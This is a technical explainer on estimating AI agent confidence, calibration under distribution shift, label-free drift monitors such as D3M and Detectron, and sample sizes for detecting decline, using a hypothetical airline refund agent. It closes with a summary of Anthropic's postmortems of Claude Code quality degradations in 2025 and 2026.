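An agent takes many actions, so anyone using token probabilities to score a whole run has to combine the actions' scores, and the method can reverse how runs rank. If one run's three actions score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 and another's all score 0.7, the first run has the higher average but the lower minimum. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested five models on four sets of tool-using tasks. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom support, one score had an AUROC of 0.725 when averaged over the run and 0.228 when taken from the first action alone. Of the 240 combinations of score, model and task set they tried, 91 ranked runs worse than guessing.

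Self-assessment did better, with an average AUROC of 0.69, close to the 0.71 for agreement between actions across repeated runs. These averages use the best variant of each method in each setting, which inflates both. On airline tasks, the AUROC for one type of self-assessment ranged from 0.23 to 0.66 depending on the model.

A model's internal activity may reveal more about whether it has succeeded than its output does. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) trained simple predictors on the internal activity of three small open-weight coding models. In each of nine settings, the best predictor had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.84, higher than methods based on token probabilities. They trained and tested each predictor on the same benchmark, so the results don't show how well it would work on new kinds of task. The method also requires access to a model's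 internal activity, which customers of closed models don't have.

### What a shift does to confidence

Calibration depends on the mix of tasks. If the refund agent states 92.6% confidence for every request, matching its accuracy before the storm, it is perfectly calibrated in testing. It becomes overconfident by nine percentage points when the storm changes the mix of requests, and it is underconfident by nearly four in the quiet month.

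Researchers first documented this problem in classifiers. According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that classifiers become less well calibrated under distribution shift, even when they keep some of their accuracy. Later work found that larger models and more training data tended to help.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that language models were most overconfident on hard tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. The models' confidence evidently changes less than their accuracy, so an operator should expect overconfidence whenever the work gets harder.

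Training can reduce calibration error but not eliminate it. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state their confidence before and after reasoning about mathematics problems. The training also improved calibration on science and general-knowledge questions, but clear calibration errors remained. Separate models trained to assess answers are less dependable under shift. In *Confidence Before Answering* (2026), they improved calibration on familiar kinds of question, but not consistently on code and factual questions.

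An agent's confidence also depends on the type of tool it uses. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools for gathering evidence, whose results can be noisy, made agents overconfident, while tools that check an answer and give a definite result kept confidence closer to actual accuracy. The refund agent's flight-status tool gathers evidence, so if it starts to return old records, the agent will have more wrong evidence and no particular reason to be less confident.

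### Estimating confidence from the whole trajectory

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, summarised the token probabilities in each run with 48 features, such as how confidence changed between steps and how it stood at the last one. A simple logistic model, trained on runs already marked right or wrong, turns these features x into a confidence score:

confidence = σ(w · x + b)

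Here w contains the weight of each feature, b is the baseline, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. On GPQA's science questions, this estimate had an ECE of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.45 and 0.59 for stated confidence.

The researchers then trained the model on one set of questions and used it on another. The table compares it with a model trained directly on the second set:

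| Trained on | Used on | ECE, direct | ECE, transferred | AUROC, direct | AUROC, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

In the last row, calibration collapsed but the ranking stayed as good as before. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a change in reasoning patterns from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. A simpler explanation is that Humanity's Last Exam is far harder than MMLU-Pro, so the baseline b was much too high. Lowering b reduces every score without changing their order. An operator could correct such an error with a modest number of newly marked runs, but changing b would not restore the ranking that the method lost on GPQA.

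Training on seven varied datasets helped. GAIA was not one of them, but the resulting model had a slightly better ECE on GAIA than a model trained on GAIA itself (0.12 compared with 0.14). Its AUROC was slightly worse (0.65 compared with 0.69).

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs neither token probabilities nor marked runs. A language model breaks the claim "the agent succeeded" into smaller claims, attaches evidence from the trajectory to each, and estimates each one's probability separately. The method then multiplies these probabilities. For a refund, the claims might be that the airline cancelled the flight (0.90), that the amount is right (0.95) and that it went to the right card (0.98), which gives 0.84. Staff can see that the cancellation is the least certain claim and check it. Each estimate costs $0.04 to $0.07.

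With the same model doing the estimating, the method compares with simply asking for a rating as follows:

| Tasks | ECE, asked | ECE, claims | AUROC, asked | AUROC, claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software bugs | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Office workflows | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Long tasks using stored skills | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The full method greatly improves calibration but not ranking. Multiplying the claims' confidence scores probably accounts for a good part of this, because it lowers scores that were too high. Ten claims at 0.95 each give 0.60, even if the claims overlap and are nearly certain to be true together. On development data, the full method had a lower ECE than a single prompt that asked for the same kind of reasoning (0.10 versus 0.38), but also a lower AUROC (0.68 versus 0.73).

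The same study includes a real counterpart of Agent D. A score based on another model's token probabilities had an ECE of only 0.10 on the software bugs, but an AUROC of 0.47. Most of its scores were close to their average of 69%, and the agents succeeded 73% of the time. All the AUROC figures for this benchmark may be somewhat too low, because King and colleagues kept the harder tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and faulty tests are probably most common in those tasks.

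The method also improved calibration with other scaffolds. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.19 to 0.05 for agents in Codex and to 0.11 for agents in Claude Code. But the method was worse at distinguishing successes from failures than simply asking agents for their confidence. Its AUROC was 0.61 in Codex and 0.54 in Claude Code, compared with 0.63 and 0.64 for asking.

A predictor trained on some agents can also be less accurate on others. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) examined a system that stops a coding run early once its confidence in the outcome passes a threshold. Cao trained it on some of ten agents and applied it to others. Most differences between the new agents were small, but the system persistently overstated GPT-5 mini's chance of success by about 14 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6's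 chance of failure by about 11. Neither error reappeared clearly on a second benchmark, where the system never became confident enough to predict success. A company that changes its agent's model therefore can't assume that its old threshold is safe, even if it would be for most models.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction turns almost any confidence score into a set of possible answers with a guaranteed error rate. Suppose the refund agent assigns a probability to "refund" and to "refuse", and the airline has 99 past requests with known correct decisions. For each one, it computes

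s = 1 − probability given to the correct decision

To be right at least 90% of the time, it uses the 90th smallest of the 99 scores as its threshold. If the threshold is 0.6, it keeps every decision with a probability of at least 40% for a new request. If two decisions split 95% to 5%, only the first is kept and the agent carries it out, but if they split 55% to 45%, both are kept and the case goes to staff.

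The guarantee requires the old and new requests to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new request's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it falls within the first 90 at least 90% of the time. This holds however poor the agent's probabilities are, but a poor agent will leave both decisions open on most requests. The guarantee applies to the average over all requests, including those that go to staff. If half the sets contain both decisions, every error falls in the other half, where the error rate could be as high as 20%.

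A shift breaks exchangeability. If the flight-status tool starts to return old records, the correct decision might get less than 40% confidence on a quarter of requests. The sets would then contain the correct decision only 75% of the time, though they might look no different. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) points out that the guarantee can also fail when the tasks stay the same but the operator changes how the model runs. An airline that replaces its model or changes the temperature needs to set the threshold again.

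Several corrections exist, each for a particular kind of shift. Under covariate shift, the airline can weight each old request by P_new(x)/P_old(x), so that requests like the new ones count for more. If Portuguese messages rise from 1% to 10%, each old Portuguese message counts ten times as much. This weighting fails if the old data contain no Portuguese messages, and if they contain only a few, the threshold depends heavily on those few. Under label shift, the weights come from the change in how often each decision is the correct one. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) adapts the approach to language models used in new subject areas.

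For drift of an unknown kind, adaptive conformal inference adjusts the permitted error rate α after every case:

new α = old α + γ × (target error rate − e)

where e is 1 if the set missed the correct decision and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers α by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005. These balance when one case in ten is a miss, so the long-run error rate stays near the target even if conditions keep changing. The method needs to know the correct decision soon after each case. An airline may learn of a wrongly refused refund only when the passenger complains, and may never learn of one it paid by mistake.

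## Detecting decline across a whole deployment

The airline may not know which decisions were correct, but it has a record of the messages, tool results and decisions for all 1,000 of the day's requests. A monitor can compare these records with those of earlier cases to look for signs that the agent has got worse, even when no single case looks suspicious.

### Tests for changed inputs

A *two-sample test* measures whether two sets of cases differ by more than chance would explain. For a single number, such as the length of a message, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

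D = max over x of |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

Here F(x) is the share of cases with a value of at most x. Suppose 40% of last month's messages and 65% of this week's have 20 words or fewer, and the gap is no larger at any other length. D is then 0.25, which is significant at the 5% level with 100 messages in each set but not with 50.

Whole messages need a different approach. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) describes several. One applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the probabilities a trained classifier gives each possible answer. Earlier researchers needed about 200 samples to detect artificial changes, such as cropped or rotated images, this way. Another trains a new classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and tests it on inputs held back from training. If it sorts 60 out of 100 correctly, when guessing would average 50,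 the probability of doing at least that well by luck is about 3%.

These tests respond to any difference, harmful or not. When the airline opens its route to Brazil, a classifier will pick out the Portuguese messages, and the test will raise an alarm even if the agent handles Portuguese perfectly. The tests can also miss concept shift. A change in the refund rules, for example, can lower the agent's accuracy without changing passengers' messages.

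### How D3M works

A more selective monitor looks for inputs on which equally good classifiers would give different answers. If several classifiers fit the familiar data about equally well but disagree on the new data, the familiar data don't settle what the right answers are, and the one in use may be wrong. (This is disagreement between different classifiers, not between runs of one agent.)

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, built a monitor called D3M on this idea. It has three steps:

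1. *Train.* The researchers train a neural network whose last layer produces a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Sampling from that distribution gives many plausible sets of answers, and the average prediction serves as the model's actual answer, ȳ.
2. *Calibrate.* They take a batch of m familiar inputs that the model didn't train on, draw 5,000 sets of answers, and record the greatest disagreement with the model's actual answers. They repeat this for 1,000 batches.
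3. *Deploy.* They compute the same figure for a batch of m new inputs and raise an alarm if it reaches a high quantile of the familiar figures, such as the 90th percentile.

For the k-th set of sampled answers ŷ, the calculation is

disagreement(k) = (number of inputs where ŷᵢ differs from ȳᵢ) / m

φ = max over k of disagreement(k)

Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 90% on each of 20 familiar inputs. The greatest disagreement in 5,000 draws will typically be 8 out of 20, and its 90th percentile over many batches is 9. If the model's confidence drops to 80% on the new inputs, the greatest disagreement will typically be 11. That exceeds 9, so D3M raises an alarm.

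The example also shows that D3M's result depends almost entirely on how confident the model is, because D3M draws the sampled answers separately for each input. D3M is therefore close to a test for falling average confidence, and it would probably miss a shift that made the model confidently wrong. But once deployed, it needs no correct answers, no retraining and no access to the original training data, which may be confidential.

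### Detection rates

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. In the heart-disease data, the model trains on patients from Cleveland and Hungary and diagnoses patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of small photographs that its makers collected to resemble an older set, CIFAR-10, as closely as possible. Camelyon17 contains images of lymph-node tissue, and the new images come from a hospital whose images were not used in training.

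The table compares D3M with Detectron, an earlier monitor by Ginsberg and colleagues. One version of Detectron counts disagreements, and the other measures the entropy of the classifiers' averaged predictions. The figures are the percentage of batches in which each method detected the shift, except for the spread, which is the standard deviation in percentage points over ten separately trained copies of D3M:

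| Data | Batch size | D3M | Spread of D3M | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 10 | 38 | 19 | 24 | 45 |
| Heart disease | 20 | 25 | 28 | 57 | 88 |
| Heart disease | 50 | 69 | 33 | 82 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 37 | 35 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 20 | 45 | 10 | 54 | 56 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 74 | 12 | 83 | 92 |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 89 | 20 | 97 | 97 |
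| Camelyon17 | 20 | 93 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Camelyon17 | 50 | 99 | 2 | 96 | 100 |

D3M's results on the heart-disease data are erratic when batches are small. Its average detection rate fell when the batch grew from 10 patients to 20, and at 20 the spread between trained copies was larger than the average. A hospital that trained one copy could get a monitor that detected most shifted batches or one that detected almost none. With 200 patients, D3M detected 99% of the shifted batches, with a spread of one percentage point.

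The comparison's setup also favours D3M. Nguyen and colleagues allowed a false alarm rate of 10% and counted only copies that stayed below it on familiar data, while Detectron's figures are for a rate of 5%. They also left out the entropy version of Detectron, which is generally the better of its two versions. So Detectron detects more, and D3M's advantages are that it takes less computation and doesn't need the training data.

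General tests for changed inputs did much worse on the subtlest shift. With batches of 50 photographs from CIFAR-10.1, the test on the classifier's output probabilities detected the shift in 12% of batches. A separate classifier trained to tell old data from new detected it in 4%, no better than the 5% expected from false alarms alone. On the heart disease data, however, the separate classifier detected the shift in 98% of batches of 50 patients.

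### A harmless shift in hospitals

A good monitor should also not raise an alarm when a shift doesn't harm the model's performance. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, using a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. They trained the model on records from before 2018 and applied it to each half-year up to the end of 2021. Accuracy barely fell, even though the period includes the start of the pandemic, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods.

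They then created a harmful shift by training the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and adding growing numbers of patients over 85, whose death rate was almost ten times as high, to the batch. Accuracy fell clearly once the older patients made up a large part of it. Every method detected the harmful shift, so D3M differed from its rivals only on the harmless one. D3M's result there is encouraging, but it covers one kind of harmless shift in one dataset, and disagreement can rise for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

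### How Detectron differs, and when disagreement misleads

Detectron trains new classifiers for every batch it checks. Each must match the original model on familiar data while disagreeing with it as often as possible on the n new inputs. Ginsberg and colleagues give each new disagreement a weight of

λ = 1/(n + 1)

With 20 new inputs, Detectron gives each disagreement a weight of 1/21, so all 20 together count slightly less than one familiar case. A classifier therefore gains nothing by getting a familiar case wrong in order to disagree on more new inputs. Detectron uses up to five classifiers in sequence, each working on the new inputs where the earlier ones failed to disagree. It then runs the same procedure on batches of familiar inputs and raises an alarm if disagreement was unusually easy to achieve on the new ones.

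*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample. A model classifies every input correctly, even after the inputs move into a region where there were no training data. Another classifier can match it on all the training data but have a different boundary in the new region. The two then disagree, and the monitor raises an alarm although the model is still correct on every input.

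The same could happen to the airline. Suppose all the basic tickets in its past cases cost less than €500, and the agent correctly refunds any bought in the past 24 hours. A rule that refunds only recent tickets *under €500* fits those cases equally well. When passengers start to buy basic tickets for €2,000, the agent refunds the recent ones and the other rule would not. The agent is right each time, but only somebody who knows the airline's policy can tell.

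Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a rise in disagreement of at least 2(κ + ε) implies lower accuracy. Here ε is the model's error rate on familiar data, and κ is an upper limit on how much the shift changes the probability of any event. But disagreement between two classifiers is an event, so its probability can't rise by more than κ, and no shift can meet the condition. The paper's guarantees against false alarms therefore cover shifts that don't increase disagreement, but not every shift that leaves accuracy intact.

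Amoukou and colleagues also measured Detectron's false alarms on a health survey. With no shift in the data, it raised an alarm in 66% of tests on batches of 100 cases and 88% of tests on batches of 1,000. The counterexample can't explain these alarms, because nothing had shifted. A test set to a 5% false alarm rate should raise an alarm in about 5% of tests on unshifted data, so something in this experiment probably broke Detectron's calibration. The result is a good reason to try any monitor on familiar data first, but it is weak evidence about disagreement in general.

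### Estimating accuracy from agreement between models

An alarm doesn't show how far accuracy has fallen. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate this without correct answers. They took many neural networks and measured how often each pair gave the same answer, first on familiar data and then on shifted data. For many shifts, the points for all the pairs fell close to a straight line. The networks' accuracies fell on almost the same line:

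Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. An operator can find the slope a and intercept b from agreement alone, then insert the model's known accuracy on familiar data to estimate its accuracy on the new data. For photographs with artificial fog, the agreement line had a = 0.870 and b = −0.239, so a network with 95% accuracy on clear photographs should get about 88.3% of the foggy ones right. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.4%.

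These estimates were off by an average of 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points on seven datasets where the pattern held, and by 3.9 points on an eighth. The average error was about five points on two datasets where the pattern failed, Camelyon17 and a set of wildlife photographs. Operators can detect this failure in advance because the agreement points don't form a line either. A straight line explained at least 97% of the variation in agreement for the six main shifts where the method worked, but only 23% for Camelyon17 and 42% for the wildlife photographs. Detecting a shift is a separate problem from measuring its damage, since D3M and Detectron detected the Camelyon17 shift almost every time.

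Baek and colleagues found that the two lines matched only for neural networks, not for other classifiers such as random forests. *Beyond Top-Class Agreement* (Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick, 2023) compared 19 image classifiers on artificially corrupted photographs and found that the pattern weakened as the classifiers' calibration error grew. Calibration often worsens under shift, so the method may be least dependable when an operator most needs it.

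The method also requires several models, though saved copies from different stages of one model's training gave fairly good estimates. An airline that buys its model has no such copies, but it could give the same requests to models from several companies and compare their decisions. It is unclear whether agreement and accuracy would follow the same line for tool-calling agents. Ding found that models from different companies share some errors. Old records from the status tool could also mislead all the models without reducing their agreement.

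### Why repeated checks need a different test

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time the airline uses it. If the airline tests a fresh batch every day and nothing ever changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79

Testing each batch at a stricter level would prevent this but make real declines harder to detect. Waiting for a single large batch isn't a good solution either, because nobody knows in advance how many cases it will take to detect a decline.

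A *sequential test* allows the operator to check after every case while keeping the total chance of a false alarm below a fixed limit. It uses a confidence sequence, which is a series of bounds that all hold at once with, say, 95% probability. One simple way to build one splits the permitted 5% over all future checks in the shares 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. After t cases, the margin of error is then

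w = √(ln(t(t + 1)/α) / (2t))

With α = 0.05, the margin after 1,000 cases is 9.2 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for a test that the airline uses only once. If the agent's usual error rate is known to be 10%, the sequential test raises an alarm at an observed rate of 19.2% and the one-off test at 13.9%. Better sequential methods have narrower margins, but some loss of sensitivity compared with the one-off test is unavoidable.

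Podkopaev and Ramdas developed a sequential test for harmful shifts in 2022, but it requires the correct answer to each case. Amoukou and colleagues replaced the correct answers with a second model that estimates the size of the deployed model's error on each input. They used past cases to choose a threshold above which most inputs had large errors, then tracked the share of new inputs above it. The second model can be quite inaccurate. In one set of tests, it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, but usually no more than a quarter of the inputs it flagged turned out not to have large errors.

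In a test on US census data, models trained to predict incomes in one state in 2014 were applied to other states and years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. On average, an alarm came about 430 cases after the shift began. A version that tracked the average estimated error, instead of the share of estimated errors above a threshold, detected 1% of the harmful shifts. On the health survey with the largest batches, the method detected 74% of harmful shifts, and 4% of its alarms were false. Detectron detected 98%, but 60% of its alarms were false. An operator with few staff to investigate alarms might reasonably choose the method over Detectron, even though it missed about a quarter of the harmful shifts.

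The limit on false alarms holds only if inputs that merely look error-prone do not become more common after deployment. This condition was met in about half of the researchers' tests, and most violations in the rest were under one percentage point. The greater risk for the refund agent is a missed decline, because a second model trained while the flight-status tool was working would not flag an old record that lists a cancelled flight as on schedule.

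### Monitoring an agent

Most of these methods assume a classifier that chooses from a fixed list of answers, and researchers tested them mainly on images and tables. An agent's operator can combine two simpler sources of evidence: a fixed set of test tasks and a record of what the agent does in live cases.

For the fixed set, the airline could keep 100 past requests with known correct decisions and have the agent handle them every night in a copy of the booking system. A falling score points to a change in the model or the scaffold. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) points out that a provider can update a model outside its customers' procedures for approving changes, so the test is worth running even when the airline has changed nothing. But the test set won't reveal a new kind of request or a fault in the live status tool, and the airline has to update the expected decisions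 whenever its refund rules change.

Live records can also reveal those problems, though less directly. Useful measures include how often the agent uses each tool, how many calls return errors, how many steps a run takes, how much it costs, and how often the agent refuses a refund. If refusals rise from 60% of 1,000 requests to 66% of the next 1,000, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large is about 0.5%. The agent has almost certainly begun to refuse a larger share of requests, but it may be right to do so, because more passengers may be asking for refunds they aren't entitled to.

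Comparing the live measures with the nightly score helps narrow down the cause. If refusals rise but the nightly score stays the same, the airline should first check its tools and its passengers' requests. If the score also falls, it should check the model, the prompts and any recent update. A rise in tool errors or retries usually indicates an announced fault. A silent fault may leave errors, cost and length unchanged, so the share of refusals could be the only live measure that changes.

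### How many runs a small decline requires

Small declines are expensive to detect. To distinguish a success rate of p₁ from one of p₂, the number of runs needed in each group is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real decline of this size, z₂ is 0.84. If success falls from 90% to 87%, then

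n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1131) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,770

The airline would need about 1,770 runs from before the decline and another 1,770 from after it. The number depends heavily on the size of the fall:

| Fall in success rate | Runs in each group |
|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 60 |
| 90% to 80% | 200 |
| 90% to 87% | 1,770 |
| 90% to 89% | 14,700 |
| 99% to 98% | 2,320 |

The airline handles 1,000 requests a day, but someone has to check whether each decision was right. If staff check 50 a day, they will need about 35 days after the decline begins to check 1,770. By then the agent will have made about 1,060 more wrong decisions than it would have at its old success rate.

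Repeating a fixed set of tasks can reduce the number of runs, depending on how consistent the agent is. The formula above treats each run as a fresh task. When the same tasks appear in both groups, differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out, and only the variation between runs of the same task remains. That variation follows directly from outcome consistency, C, which is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks:

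average of p(1 − p) = (1 − C)/4

If C is 0.80 both before and after the decline, each variance in the formula becomes 0.05, and the airline needs about 870 runs in each group instead of 1,770. An agent like Agent A, which always gets the same result on the same task, needs only one run per task, and any change in its results is real. An agent like Agent B, which is equally likely to fail on every task, gets no reduction, so inconsistent agents are harder to monitor. C should be estimated from many runs per task, because estimates from only a few runs are too high. The drawback of this method is that the result applies only to the tasks in the set.

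Live measures don't require anyone to check the agent's decisions, but small changes in them also take time to detect. If the status tool's old records cause the agent to refuse 20 more passengers a day, refusals rise from 60% to 62% of requests. Detecting this rise with 80% power takes about 9,300 requests from before the change and as many from after it. At the airline's volume, each set takes more than nine days to collect.

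### Agent-drift indices

Several measures running side by side can produce many false alarms, so it is tempting to merge them into one score. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes an Agent Stability Index for systems of several cooperating agents. It averages 12 measures, each scaled so that 1 is perfectly stable, in four groups:

index = 0.30 × responses + 0.25 × tool use + 0.25 × coordination + 0.20 × behavioural limits

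The measures include the similarity of answers to equivalent requests, the order of tool calls, how often agents agree, and how often a person has to correct the result. Rath uses an agent system's first 20 interactions as its baseline and calculates the index over windows of 50. An index below 0.75 for three consecutive windows counts as drift.

Rath reports that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and that task success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifted ones. These figures come from 847 simulated workflows. The simulation imitates GPT-4 and two Claude 3 models, and its settings determine which answers count as correct. The figures therefore follow from the simulation's assumptions, and are not evidence that real agents decline at this rate or that the index would detect such a decline.

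Because the index is an average, it can hide a severe failure. If people suddenly had to correct every result, the measure of human corrections would fall from 1 to 0, but with the other 11 measures still perfect, the index would drop only to 0.93. Even if all three measures of tool use fell to zero, the index would be exactly 0.75, which is not below the threshold. The airline would do better to set a separate alarm for the rate of human corrections, the measure in the index closest to actual accuracy.

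The baseline of 20 interactions is also very short. If an agent refuses 60% of requests in the long run, its refusal rate over 20 interactions has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so a stable agent could easily appear to drift if its baseline happened to be unusual.

Narayanan and Nagaraj propose monitoring an agent's written reasoning, because an agent's decisions can stay the same while its reasons change. Their method turns the reasoning from each run into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how far new runs have moved from a set of approved ones. Their evidence also comes from a simulation, this one of 17 agents in a financial institution. The method separated the agents with altered reasoning from the unaltered ones, but the researchers had created the alterations themselves.

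Their most useful result concerns false alarms. With a common way of setting the threshold, the monitor flagged about 90% of the unaltered agents in the highest risk class, because the threshold was based on a different sample size from the one used in live monitoring. The problem disappeared when they used the same calculation and sample size for both. This lesson applies however realistic the simulation is. Suppose the airline measures normal variation in batches of 500 requests, finds that refusals stay within about four points of 60%, and then applies that limit to batches of 20. One refusal more or less now moves the rate by five points, so any count other than exactly 12 raises an alarm, which would happen in 82% of normal batches.

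## What happened when deployed agents got worse

Declines in real deployments can be harder to recognise than those that researchers create to test their monitors. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two that affected Claude Code, its coding agent. Changes in Anthropic's own system caused both declines, rather than changes in what users asked the agent to do.

### Three server faults in 2025

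Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers August and September 2025. Users began to report worse answers in early August, but Anthropic had trouble telling these reports from ordinary complaints and did not open an investigation until late August. It found three faults in the systems that run its models:

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 4 to 16 September |
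| Answers contained out-of-place characters and code errors | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| The most probable token sometimes disappeared | 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 to 12 September |

The routing error sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a longer context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share. It peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got several bad answers in a row.

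A faulty setting on Google's TPU chips caused the out-of-place characters by occasionally giving a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer.

Anthropic had already worked around the disappearing tokens in December 2024. Its models calculate token probabilities at 16-bit precision, but the compiler converted some operations to 32-bit. Different parts of the calculation could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token sometimes dropped out. In August 2025 Anthropic deployed what it thought was a proper fix and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. With some models and batch sizes, a fast method for finding the most probable tokens could pick entirely the wrong ones. This bug could appear or disappear depending on whether engineers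 had their debugging tools switched on.

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups did not reveal the decline. The company says one reason is that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. It also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Complaints were the best signal. They spiked on 29 August, but engineers did not immediately connect them with a routine change made that day.

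Anthropic's first public description understated the problem. On 9 September, the company reported two bugs in its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), and wrote that one had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Its postmortem, published by 17 September, reported a third bug and the figures of 16% and 30%. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters, replaced the fast method with an exact one, and developed more sensitive evaluations to run continuously on its live systems.

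### Three product changes in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a decline in quality in March and April 2026. This time the faults were in the scaffold and its settings, and customers using the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly lower intelligence with much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon complained that the agent seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on the default, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

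On 26 March Anthropic introduced a bug that made the agent lose its earlier reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has access to the reasons for each edit. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the software kept clearing it at every later turn. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The bug also prevented the system from reusing stored text between calls, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

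The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and Anthropic's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. They fixed it on 10 April. The affected sessions, which Anthropic calls a "corner case", are routine for some users. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026), a comment on the postmortem of the same title, an independent developer reports having 11 such sessions open and estimates that he spends more time in them than in new ones.

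On 16 April Anthropic told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in its final reply, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the word limits on 20 April. A single bad result among many evaluations could be due to chance, though that is less likely when two models show the same drop.

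The best outside evidence comes from users' logs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. The audit found that Claude had shifted from doing research first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Both findings fit the causes Anthropic identified.

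Other figures are weaker evidence. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports one security company's estimate that code quality fell by 47%, but doesn't explain how the company combined defects, security problems and completion rates into that figure. The article also cites tests in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These rates are almost the same and belong to different models, so they aren't evidence of a decline in Claude Code.

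According to Nolan, Anthropic's early responses implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. The company has since promised to have more staff use the public version of Claude Code and to test every change to the instructions on a broad set of evaluations for each model.

### Why partial faults look like random variation

The three changes of 2026 affected different users at different times. Lower effort and the memory bug overlapped from 26 March to 7 April, but none of the three was active between 10 and 16 April. An engineer who used the latest version to try to reproduce an old complaint on 12 April would have found nothing wrong.

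A fault that affects few requests also hardly changes the overall success rate:

fall in overall success = share of requests affected × fall in success on those requests

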